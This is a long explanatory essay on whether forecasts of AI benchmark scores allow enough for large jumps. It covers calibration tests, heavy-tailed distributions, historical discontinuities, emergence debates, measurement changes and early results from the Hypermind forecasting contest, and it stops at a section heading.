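# Do forecasts of AI benchmark scores allow enough for large jumps?

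## What it means for a forecast to be too thin-tailed

Researchers track progress in AI largely through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, such as mathematics problems with known answers or bugs in real computer programs. A system's score is usually the percentage of tasks it completes correctly, and the state of the art is the best score any AI system has reached by a given date. The state of the art is convenient to forecast because the tasks stay the same as systems improve, and anyone can look up the score on an agreed day.

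For several years, people have forecast AI benchmark scores in prize contests, on public platforms, in surveys and on expert panels, and some results have landed far outside the ranges they gave. The best-known case is the 2022 result on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. People often conclude that the ranges were too narrow, but for many of these results the ranges may instead have been wide enough and too low. A forecaster should correct the first error by widening the ranges around the same best guess, and the second by raising the best guess and leaving the width alone.

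### An invented example

Suppose the best system today solves 25% of the problems on an engineering benchmark, and a forecaster has to predict the state of the art a year from now. Her best guess is 55%. To show how sure she is, she gives a forecast distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible result. Hers is a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred at 55% with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. The standard deviation measures the distribution's width, or dispersion. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre, so her 90% interval, the range she expects to contain the result nine times in ten, runs from about 45% to 65%.

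A year later the state of the art is 79%. That is 24 points above her centre, or four standard deviations.

The bell curve is a simplification, because the state of the art cannot fall below today's 25% and no score can exceed 100%. Near 0% or 100%, forecasters do better to work on the log-odds scale, which stretches out both ends. The simplification matters little for results in the middle of the range.

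### Three faults that put a result outside the interval

Her forecast could have been wrong because the whole distribution was too low, which is called location bias. If she had centred the same curve on 70%, her interval would have run from 60% to 80% and included the result.

Her standard deviation could also have been too small. If she had kept the centre at 55% but used a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval would have run from about 30% to 80%, which again contains 79%.

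The remaining possibility is less obvious. Her centre and her standard deviation could both have been right while the shape of the curve was wrong. A normal distribution is thin-tailed: probability drops away extremely fast with distance from the centre. The Student t distribution is also a symmetric bell, but it has heavier tails, and a parameter called the degrees of freedom sets how heavy they are (fewer degrees, heavier tails). With three degrees of freedom, the chance of a result more than k standard deviations above the mean is

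1/2 − [arctan k + k/(1 + k²)]/π.

For k = 4, the formula gives 0.0031, or about 1 in 320. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives about 1 in 32,000.

| Result at least | Standard deviations above 55% | Chance, normal | Chance, Student t (3 degrees of freedom, same standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 11 |
| 67% | 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 49 |
| 73% | 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 140 |
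| 79% | 4 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 320 |
| 85% | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 620 |

For thresholds up to two standard deviations above the mean, the heavy-tailed curve gives a smaller chance of a higher result than the normal curve does, because it puts more probability near the centre to offset its heavier tails. Its 90% interval, about 47% to 63%, is therefore narrower than the normal one. If results followed the t curve, the forecaster's normal 90% intervals would catch about 93% of them. Anyone who checked only those intervals would think her slightly too cautious, even though her probability for a result like 79% would be too low by a factor of a hundred.

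Heavy tails arise naturally if progress is uneven. For example, results might vary around the forecast with a standard deviation of 4 points in nine years out of ten, and 14.7 points in the tenth, when someone finds a new training method. The standard deviation over all years would still be 6 points, but the chance of a result of 79% or more would now be about 1 in 200, nearly all of it from the years with a new method. The Student t distribution is a smooth version of this mixture, in which the standard deviation varies continuously from case to case.

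A forecast can be too thin-tailed because it has too little dispersion, or because it has the right dispersion but the wrong shape. Location bias is a different error, although it can produce the same kind of miss. We can't distinguish between these errors from one result. The 79% shows that the forecast was very probably wrong, but each of the repairs above would have raised the probability the forecast gave to that result.

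### Coverage and outcome percentiles

With many forecasts, the simplest test is coverage, the share of results that fall inside the stated intervals. For example, 90% intervals should contain 90% of results. This test is imprecise for small samples. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 90% intervals expects one miss, but has about a 7% chance of three or more.

Coverage also doesn't show why too few results fall inside the intervals. Suppose one forecaster has the right dispersion but centres every distribution one standard deviation too low, and another has the right centre but states standard deviations only 68% as large as they should be. Both forecasters' 90% intervals will contain about 74% of results, but the misses will fall in different places. The first forecaster will see 26% of results land above the interval and fewer than 1% below it, while the second will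 see 13% land on each side.

Outcome percentiles keep this information. An outcome percentile is the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the actual result fell; statisticians call it the probability integral transform, or PIT. *Combining Multivariate Density Forecasts Using Predictive Criteria* (2008) gives the example of a result at the median of the forecast, which gets a value of 0.5, and one at the 90th percentile, which gets 0.9. The invented result of 79% would get 0.99997. If the forecasts are right, results should fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution a tenth of the time, so a histogram of outcome percentiles should be flat.

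Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, explain how a histogram that isn't flat is usually read. A U shape, with results piled up at both ends, often means the distributions are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a triangle that rises towards one end means location bias. They also point out that the histogram shows coverage. If it has 20 bars, the 18 central ones hold the results that fell inside the 90% intervals. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) gives an example in which a standard deviation three-quarters of the right size is enough to produce a visible U. For a normal distribution, that error reduces the coverage of 90% intervals to 78%.

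Results that fall both above and below a forecast's range are the clearest evidence that the range is too narrow, because a constant bias in one direction cannot explain them. Centering the forecast too low makes results above the range more common but results below it rarer. Only a range that is too narrow makes both more common. If every miss is on the high side, the forecast may only be centered too low, or it may be too narrow and centered too low by a smaller amount. The analyst needs another way to tell these apart.

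The state of the art on a benchmark cannot fall, so a forecast can be too high only by the amount of progress it predicted, but it can be too low by much more. If jumps are the main source of surprise, the true distribution has a long upper tail and almost no lower tail, and a forecaster who leaves out the upper tail will mainly see scores land above the forecast range. Scores below the range are good evidence that a forecaster's ranges were too narrow, but the absence of such scores does not show that the ranges were wide enough.

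The U shape is not conclusive either. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001), a paper from weather forecasting, points out that conditional bias can also produce it. If a forecaster is consistently too low on mathematics benchmarks and too high on robotics benchmarks, the pooled results will pile up at both ends, even if each of her distributions has the right width. The remedy is to draw a separate histogram for each subject where there are enough results.

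Pooling can also hide faults completely. Gneiting and his co-authors simulated a forecaster, borrowed from the weather paper, who each round picks at random from three bad forecasts, which are too high by half a standard deviation, too low by the same amount, and 30% too wide. Although every forecast was wrong, the histogram over 10,000 rounds was nearly flat and the 90% intervals contained 89.5% of results.

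Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, computed outcome percentiles for 69 resolved questions about AI from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Taken together, the percentiles passed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for flatness, but opposite location biases had cancelled out. Benchmark results came in higher than forecast, while computing power and numbers of research papers came in lower. Passing the test is also weak evidence that the distributions were wide enough. With 69 results, the test rejects flatness only when the cumulative share of outcome percentiles differs from that of a flat histogram by about 16 points. Forecasts narrow enough to cut coverage from 90% to 74%, as in the example above, differ by only about 9 points and would usually pass.

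### Why the shape of the tail is so hard to check

A forecaster with the right centre and standard deviation but the wrong tails will usually pass all of these tests, because so few results fall in the tails. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary calibration does not imply calibrated tails. Contests often pay out by proper scoring rules, which penalise forecasts in such a way that a forecaster does best, on average, by stating what she really believes. Yet no proper scoring rule can separate the true distribution from one with the wrong tail behaviour. The paper takes this result from earlier work and extends it to sets of scoring rules used together.

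They propose two checks that use a high threshold. The occurrence check is whether results pass the threshold as often as the forecasts implied. The severity check is whether the results that pass it overshoot by as much as the forecasts implied. In the invented example, a threshold of 70% is 2.5 standard deviations above the centre. The chance of passing it is 0.6% under the normal curve and 1.1% under the t curve, a difference that would take hundreds of forecasts to establish. Severity separates the curves much more sharply. If a result is above 70%, the chance that it also exceeds 79% is about 0.5% under the normal curve and 27% under the t curve. A handful of results beyond the threshold could therefore be informative, provided that the forecasts had the right centre and dispersion, which is the point in dispute for AI benchmarks.

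Giving extra weight to the tail when scoring can favour the wrong forecaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues drew samples of 100 results from a heavy-tailed distribution and compared two forecasts: a normal curve, and an equal mixture of that curve with the true distribution. The mixture is the better forecast by any proper score. But as they moved the emphasis further into the tail, the normal curve scored better more and more often under two of the three weighted scores they tried. Most samples contained no results that far out, and when a region contains no results, the forecast that gave it less probability gets the better score. A short record of benchmark scores without large jumps favours thin-tailed forecasts in the same way.

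### The spread of best guesses is not an interval

Published forecasts often pool many people's guesses, and readers can mistake the spread of those guesses for the forecasters' uncertainty. Suppose 100 people forecast the invented benchmark. Their best guesses average 55%, and 90 of them lie between 50% and 60%. A chart that shades this range shows how much the forecasters disagree, though it looks like a forecast with a 90% interval. Each forecaster may be very unsure, with a personal standard deviation of 12 points, and still have reached nearly the same best guess as the others, perhaps by extending the same trend line.

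Averaging the 100 distributions gives a distribution whose variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average variance of the individual distributions plus the variance of the best guesses. Here that is 12² + 3² = 153, so the standard deviation is 12.4 points and the 90% interval runs from about 35% to 75%. A result of 70% would be above almost every best guess but well inside this interval. Someone who mistook the shaded band for a forecast interval would wrongly conclude that the forecasts were badly calibrated. The opposite mistake is also possible. When forecasters disagree widely, each can be far too sure, and the broad spread of their best guesses then makes the group look less confident than any of its members.

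Comparing a result with a median best guess can reveal only location error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review by a research group that collects data on AI, found that the median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, was 20 percentage points too low. Whether a miss of that size shocked the respondents depends on the range each had in mind.

### Ten results may be two or three surprises

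The tests above assume that results are independent, but benchmark results are correlated. One new model or training method can raise the state of the art on a dozen benchmarks within a month. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean identical rankings). The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 across categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* acknowledges that part of this correlation is an artefact, because when the models compared are years apart, the newer one wins on almost any task.

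Other analyses have looked for a single factor of general capability, and they differ more on how much it explains than on whether it exists. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* attributes about half of the variation in scores to this factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% to it across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% in a snapshot of frontier models, where differences in release date should matter less.

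These numbers describe scores, but judging forecasters depends on the correlation between forecast *errors*. That correlation could well be lower, since part of what benchmarks have in common is steady growth that forecasters foresaw. Still, even a modest correlation makes a set of results much less informative. For estimating an average error, n results whose errors all correlate at r provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Ten results are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones if the correlation is 0.3, and to 1.8 if it is 0.5. If all ten moved together perfectly, they would all fall outside a calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals one time in ten, compared with one time in ten billion if they were independent.

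Results from the same date call for the most caution. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), the guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, warns that errors of forecasts made on the same date may be correlated, which may violate the assumptions of formal tests. If scores on ten AI benchmarks all beat their forecasts in one year, the forecasters may have a lasting location bias, or the year may have brought one large shared jump that a heavier tail would have allowed for. It takes results from several years to tell which. A year with both high and low misses is easier to interpret, because a shared jump pushes results in only one direction.

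### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasts after something surprising has happened, which can make a perfect forecaster look worse than a biased one. Lerch et al. show this with a simulation in which each result is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know in advance, with variance 1/3, and pure noise, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster knows the first part exactly and states the correct distribution for the noise. An "extremist" has the same knowledge but adds 2.5 to every forecast, where the overall standard deviation is 1. Over 10,000 results, the perfect forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the extremist's was 2.51. On the highest 5% of results, however, the extremist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

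Looking only at the top results distorts interval coverage just as badly. In the same set-up, about half of those top results lie above the perfect forecaster's 90% interval, compared with only 5% of all results. A critic who collected only the famous cases would find coverage of roughly 50% and wrongly conclude that the forecasts were far too narrow. The distortion is worst when outcomes are mostly noise. When forecasters can know most of what will happen in advance, the perfect forecaster stays ahead even on the extreme cases.

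Lerch and his co-authors also found this pattern in economic data. Of four statistical models of US economic growth, one scored best over all quarters from 1985 to mid-2011, but a plain baseline model scored better than it did on the weakest tenth or so of those quarters. Incentives are also a problem, because forecasters who know that people will check their forecasts only after a catastrophe or a triumph have reason to exaggerate the chance of one, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) observes.

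Scoring all the forecasts avoids this distortion. An analyst can still select forecasts by the probability stated beforehand, for instance only those where the forecaster put the chance of a jump below 5%, but selecting them by what happened brings the distortion back. For AI benchmarks, the analyst has to choose the questions before the results come in and score all of them, including those where the state of the art moved about as much as expected.

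## How big the jumps in benchmark scores have been

To judge whether forecasters allowed enough for jumps, we need to know how large jumps have been and how often they happen. This is harder to determine than it looks from the famous cases, because the same score can count as a jump or as ordinary progress, depending on the earlier trend an analyst compares it with and the scale they use.

### Jumps measured in years of earlier progress

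The research group AI Impacts developed an exact measure while studying past technologies, in order to learn how likely abrupt progress in AI might be. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group went on extending until 2020, defines the size of a jump as the number of years by which a result is early:

jump = (new record − previous record) / earlier yearly rate − years since the previous record.

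In an example from AI Impacts, a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. At the usual rate, that 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years, but it took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that the formula gives zero if a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once. Estimating the earlier rate of progress takes the most judgement. The researchers decided case by case whether a trend was linear or exponential and when it had begun. After two jumps in a row, they usually treated the faster pace as the new trend. They called a jump robust only if the earlier data followed a trend clear enough for the new point to depart from it.

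AI Impacts examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to the temperatures at which materials superconduct, and found that 20 of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress. Of the 88 jumps it counted, 14 were both large and robust. On average, large robust jumps made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend but supplied 14% of its total progress, which is roughly the pattern of a heavy-tailed distribution. However, AI Impacts looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so it offers its frequencies only as a loose upper bound.

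Most of the jumps were also in narrow measures. Sixteen trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, had 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends that came closer to measuring a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a person could gin in a day, had two jumps in total.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The rating of the best chess program had no such jump from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition competition, mislabelled 16.4% of images, while every earlier entrant had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that this improvement equalled three to six years of progress.

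A ten-year threshold is far too coarse to show how often AI benchmark scores jump. Percentage scores stop at 100%, so a benchmark at 40% that has been gaining 15 points a year has only four years of progress left, and no result on it could be ten years early. A much smaller jump can still make a one-year forecast badly wrong. In the invented engineering benchmark example, the forecaster expected the score to rise from 25% to 55%, and it reached 79%. On AI Impacts' measure, that result was only 0.8 years early, but it was four standard deviations above the centre of her forecast.

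Near the bottom of the range, by contrast, the measure exaggerates jumps. If a score rises from 1% to 2% in one year and reaches 12% in the next, the formula gives a jump of nine years. A rise from zero would count as infinitely many years, so AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* excludes such rises when it describes large jumps as rare. New benchmarks often start close to zero because people design them to be too hard for current systems.

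The formula also needs an earlier trend, which the two best-known cases lack. MATH was months old when people began forecasting scores on it in August 2021. FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original problems that typically take a research mathematician hours, was about a month old when scores on it first rose sharply in December 2024. In both cases, "jump" can only mean a large rise in score over a short time.

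### Score histories on two scales

A gain of five percentage points means something different at 2% than at 50%. The log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score, allows for this. On this scale, the steps from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% are each about 1.0.

The table shows how scores on several benchmarks have changed, on both scales. The 2025 figures for OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop), Cybench and SWE-bench Verified (500 real software problems in Python projects) come from Epoch AI, as does FrontierMath's score at the end of that year. FrontierMath's 94% comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge across many subjects. Phan and colleagues reported its first score in the benchmark's own paper in January 2025, and Anthropic reported the second for its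 model Claude Fable 5.2.

| Benchmark | Earlier record | Later record | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9%, August 2021 | 50.3%, June 2022 | 43 | 2.6 |
| FrontierMath | 2%, late 2024 | about 25%, December 2024 | 23 | 2.8 |
| FrontierMath | about 25%, December 2024 | 40.7%, end of 2025 | 16 | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath | 40.7%, end of 2025 | 94%, September 2026 | 53 | 3.1 |
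| Humanity's Last Exam | 8%, January 2025 | 74.2% with tools, November 2026 | 66 | 3.5 |
| OSWorld | 24.5%, start of 2025 | 72.6%, end of 2025 | 48 | 2.1 |
| Cybench | 35%, start of 2025 | 82%, end of 2025 | 47 | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, start of 2025 | 80.9%, end of 2025 | 26 | 1.2 |

The rise on MATH was nearly twice the first rise on FrontierMath in percentage points, but the two were about equal in log-odds. Todd says some of his forecasts were too low because he had not appreciated that a move from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. The three moves are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2 in log-odds.

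MATH also looks less exceptional in the log-odds column. It gained 2.6 in ten months, about one and a half times the pace of OSWorld and Cybench in 2025. If young benchmarks normally gain two or more a year, forecasters who predicted much less needed to centre their distributions higher, rather than keep the same centre and fatten the tails. The comparison somewhat overstates the case for this view, because progress has been faster since 2024 than it was in 2022.

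These benchmarks are also not a random sample, and benchmarks that stall attract little comment. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests whether a system can still recognise pictures after small changes designed to mislead it. It was in the same forecasting contest as MATH. In June 2022 its record was still below the 70.4% that forecasters had expected, in a year when results on MATH far exceeded the forecasts.

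Whether a rise in scores looks like a jump can depend on the combination of scale and starting point. If FrontierMath's rise from 40.7% to 94% is treated, for simplicity, as a single nine-month step, the number of years of progress it represents at the earlier trend's rate depends on whether that trend includes the December 2024 jump.

| Start of the earlier trend | Jump measured in points | Jump measured in log-odds |
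|---|---|---|
| 2%, before the December 2024 result | 0.6 years | 0.1 years |
| 25%, after the December 2024 result | 2.6 years | 3.6 years |

Progress in 2026 was almost exactly on trend if the first leap counts as part of normal progress, but it was another large surprise if the trend starts after that leap.

In the older data that AI Impacts studied, the size of a jump also depends on the measure and the trend chosen. AlexNet's result was three years ahead of trend on the raw error rate, four on its logarithm and six on its reciprocal. The tonnage of British warships jumped more than ten years ahead of linear or exponential trends eleven times, but a hyperbola, which curves upward ever more steeply, fits the same record with no such jumps.

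Log-odds has weaknesses too, because it makes small differences near 0% and 100% look large. On a test of 290 problems, going from 1% to 2% takes about three more correct answers, but in log-odds it is about as large a gain as going from 25% to 40.7%, which takes about 45. Going from 99% to 99.9% is a gain of 2.3, nearly as much as the whole rise on MATH. The sensible choice is a scale on which earlier progress ran in a fairly straight line, provided the analyst chooses it before seeing the result.

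### Records move only when someone publishes

Some of the unevenness comes from when results are reported. The state of the art stays flat until somebody reports a better result, then rises by all the progress made since the last one. The 50.3% on MATH came out on 30 June 2022, the same day the forecasting contest recorded the top score, so a deadline one day earlier would have produced a much lower answer.

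Chance variation in the number of new records can make a benchmark score hard to forecast, even without any breakthroughs. Suppose a benchmark score stands at 25%, each month brings a one-in-three chance of a new record, and every new record adds exactly 0.5 in log-odds. A forecaster who knows all this should expect four records in a year, which would raise the score to 71%. But there is an 88% chance of between two and six records, which would put the score anywhere from 48% to 87%. Real releases come more regularly than this, which would narrow the range, but their gains vary in size, which would widen it.

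Gains are also less uneven over longer periods. In the same example, the standard deviation of the gain is 1.4 times its average over one month but only 0.4 times over a year. A forecast for next month may therefore need much heavier tails than a forecast for next year.

### All-or-nothing scoring and the emergence debate

A typical mathematics benchmark gives no credit for a solution with nine correct steps out of ten. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a system gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. It then solves the problem with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 60% to 70%, 80% and 90%, the score rises from 0.6% to 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9%. Equal increases in p therefore raise the score by about 2, 8 and 24 percentage points. In log-odds, the gains are nearly equal, at 1.6, 1.4 and 1.5.

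If MATH problems worked like this, the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% would mean that reliability on a single step went from 77% to 93%. That is a smaller increase than the one in the overall score, but it would still remove more than two-thirds of the errors on each step.

The same effect has occurred in physical technology. Aeroplanes got faster for years after 1903, but the record for crossing the Atlantic didn't change because none could fly that far. When a converted bomber crossed non-stop in 1919, the record reflected all those gains at once. AI Impacts counts the jump as 351 years of progress in the speed of delivering a military payload.

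Researchers have argued since 2022 about how much of the abruptness in language models' progress comes from scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appear when models that performed at random on a task do far better beyond a certain size. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that these abilities might be a mirage. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim, that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities". On their account, exact-match accuracy jumps even though the probability a model assigns to each correct piece of the answer rises smoothly.

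Later experiments suggest that scoring only partly explains the jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice tests during training. It measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a model's stated probabilities and the truth. The last two are continuous, so they should have removed any illusion of a jump created by marking answers right or wrong. All three began to improve only once the model's pre-training loss, its average error in predicting text, had fallen below a certain level.

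*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that chance also matters. Models trained in the same way, except for the random seed that sets their starting values, fell into two clusters, successes and failures. To rule out all-or-nothing scoring as the cause, the researchers replaced exact matching with a continuous error, which was the loss on each answer's worst-predicted token (a word or fragment of a word), averaged over answers. The two clusters remained for models that learned to add numbers. If frontier models behave similarly, forecasters could not use a trend line to predict which training run will produce a jump.

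*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, describes contrary evidence from a re-analysis of public leaderboard results for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks had the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues described. This does not directly contradict the experiments, because a plot of thousands of assorted models will show a gentle slope if each family of models crosses its threshold at a different size.

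Forecasters have to predict the official score, whoever is right about emergence. The record score on an exact-match benchmark can jump even when the underlying skill improves smoothly. But the argument that emergence is a mirage implies that some jumps are foreseeable. Someone who tracked partial credit, or success on single steps, could see a jump coming while the official score was still near zero.

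### One method, several benchmarks

Larger jumps tend to come with new ways of training or running models, but the same advance can raise scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, reasons at length before it answers. According to Epoch AI, it raised the score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, gains of 2.7 and 0.7 in log-odds. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, the score rose only from 0.60 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 is the level of human experts.

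Averaging over benchmarks therefore makes releases look smaller. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle environments that come without instructions. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, Astra scored 166, against 164 and 162 for two rival or earlier models, Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored a record 170 on the index for mathematics alone, but trailed the leader on software engineering, 164 to 167. In AI Impacts' cases, such as warships and cotton gins, most of the jumps were also in the narrowest measures. Large jumps are therefore most likely to surprise people who forecast single benchmarks.

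### Apparent jumps from changes in the test

Part of a recorded jump can come from the conditions of the test. For example, o3 scored 25% when OpenAI let it use an exceptional amount of computation on each problem, but the version OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. A rise from 2% to 10% is 1.7 in log-odds, compared with 2.8 for a rise from 2% to 25%.

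The gap is even wider for the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% with a Python tool and Epoch AI measured 11%. The difference of 1.3 in log-odds is half the famous rise on MATH, even though both tests were nominally of the same model. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by a former olympiad medallist, discusses the discrepancy. A member of Epoch AI's team commented there that both announcements gave two scores, one of at most 10% and the other of at least 25%. Headlines used the higher score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the gap: more computation, better supporting software, and a different selection of problems (180 in OpenAI's test, 290 in Epoch AI's).

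Replacing the 25% with 10% makes FrontierMath's successive gains 1.7, 1.8 and 3.1, so the jump in December 2024 becomes part of a fairly continuous rise. This series also has flaws. The 10% was one model's score and not necessarily the record at the time, and in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the amount of text a model could generate per problem tenfold because models kept reaching the limit.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes an update of 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The 2025 record of 40.7% was set on the old version, and the 94% from September 2026 was presumably set on the new one. As a rough upper limit on the effect, if the 2025 record-holder missed every faulty problem because of the error, and the corrected problems were no harder than the rest, it would have scored about 71% on a sound test. The corrections would then account for 1.3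 of the 3.1 gained in log-odds in 2026. The true share is probably smaller, since a system can still pass a problem that contains an error, but even at this limit the log-odds rose by 1.9 in nine months.

The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 recorded a score of 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in its standard set-up and 99.9% in another, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). The second set-up let the model carry its reasoning over from one request to the next and compressed long conversations. It also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098. The gap between the scores is 6.4 in log-odds, which is larger than any rise in the table of score histories, although much of it arises because log-odds magnify differences near 100%. A forecast of the ARC-AGI-3 score would be close to meaningless if it didn't specify the set-up.

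In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record up to 12 August 2026 for problems of this kind, covering 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions. To connect progress to its causes, he needed systems with both a known amount of training computation and a measured time horizon, but only seven had both. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. Developers had kept the computation secret for 19 of the 27 closed systems, and none of the 35 systems with openly available weights had a time horizon from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons.

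Costa also tested whether scores stay comparable when a benchmark changes version. Seven systems had time horizons on both the old and the new edition of METR's test. Where one system's horizon was double another's on the old edition, it was about 2.3 times as long on the new one. A forecaster who joined the two series without adjustment would see faster progress, partly because the test had changed. Six systems had taken both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The gaps between these systems were nearly the same size on both tests when measured in log-odds (a ratio of 0.98), but 31% wider on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points.

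These links are based on very few systems. Costa calculates that they could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more, and that detecting one of 10% would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. His percentages describe only the measurements he selected. Of the 71 substantive measurements, 52 (73%) came from METR's programme, so errors in its tasks or methods would affect all 52 together. Costa concludes that forecasters should include changes in the measuring instrument in their uncertainty, which is a reason for wider ranges even where AI itself progresses smoothly.

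### What a test for heavy tails would need

The evidence here for heavy tails in benchmark progress is a set of striking cases and AI Impacts' count of jumps in other technologies. Neither gives the probability that a benchmark score will beat its trend by a given amount. Estimating that probability would require fitting distributions to a large set of score changes and testing whether a heavy-tailed distribution predicts new changes better than a normal one.

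The set of benchmarks would have to include every one that met a rule fixed in advance, such as publication in a given year, so that stalled benchmarks count too. It would need the record score at regular intervals, including those with no change. The analyst would measure each change against a trend fitted only to earlier data, on a scale chosen beforehand. Whenever the test, the tools or the computing budget changed, some systems would have to be tested under both the old and the new conditions.

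The collection of score changes would also have to be large. Under the normal and Student t curves compared earlier, results more than three standard deviations above the mean occur once in 740 cases and once in 140, respectively. A hundred independent changes would contain 0.1 such results on average under the normal curve and 0.7 under the Student t curve, so even if the tails were heavy, about half of the collections of that size would have none. Five hundred changes would contain 0.7 or 3.6 on average, which begins to be informative. Twelve benchmarks measured every quarter for five years give 240 changes, but those from the same quarter are related. If their correlation is 0.3, the 240 are worth only about 56 independent changes for estimating an average, and estimating how often rare events occur takes far more data.

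## Prize contests, crowd platforms and prediction markets

A forecast distribution recorded before a result shows how wide a range people gave, and comparing it with the result shows whether their forecasts were too high or too low. Prize contests and crowd platforms have collected such distributions since about 2019, and prediction markets have more recently provided prices for ranges of scores.

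### The first year of the Hypermind contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Participants predicted the state of the art on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025 for four benchmarks: MATH, MMLU, adversarial CIFAR-10, and Something Something v2, a test of video recognition. They entered full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their 90% intervals as well as their best guesses.

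| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Position relative to the 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside |

A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives four independent 90% intervals has about a 5% chance of missing two or more (1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³). These four results were not independent, because the same advances in language models can raise both MATH and MMLU scores. If a forecaster always missed both of those or neither, the chance would be 11%. The number of misses is therefore only weak evidence against the forecasters.

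The size of the errors is better evidence. On MATH, forecasters expected the score to rise by 0.7 in log-odds, and it rose by 2.6. On MMLU, where the record had been 49.8%, they expected a rise of 0.3, and the score rose by 0.7. They also predicted 21% on MATH for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025, so the record in June 2022 almost matched their forecast for three years later. Steinhardt (2022) described progress on MATH as "much faster than predicted" in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*

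However, raising every forecast in the contest would have made the one for adversarial CIFAR-10 worse. The result was already almost four points below the forecast, in the lower part of the distribution, and a higher centre might have put it below the interval.

The deadline also mattered, because Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% on MATH only on 30 June, the day of the deadline. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the previous record was 7%. A good forecast for that date needed two peaks, one near 7% in case nobody published a better result in time, and one much higher in case somebody did. A single narrow bell curve centred on 50% would have put almost no probability on 7%, which was still the record on 29 June.

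### How much the platform was to blame

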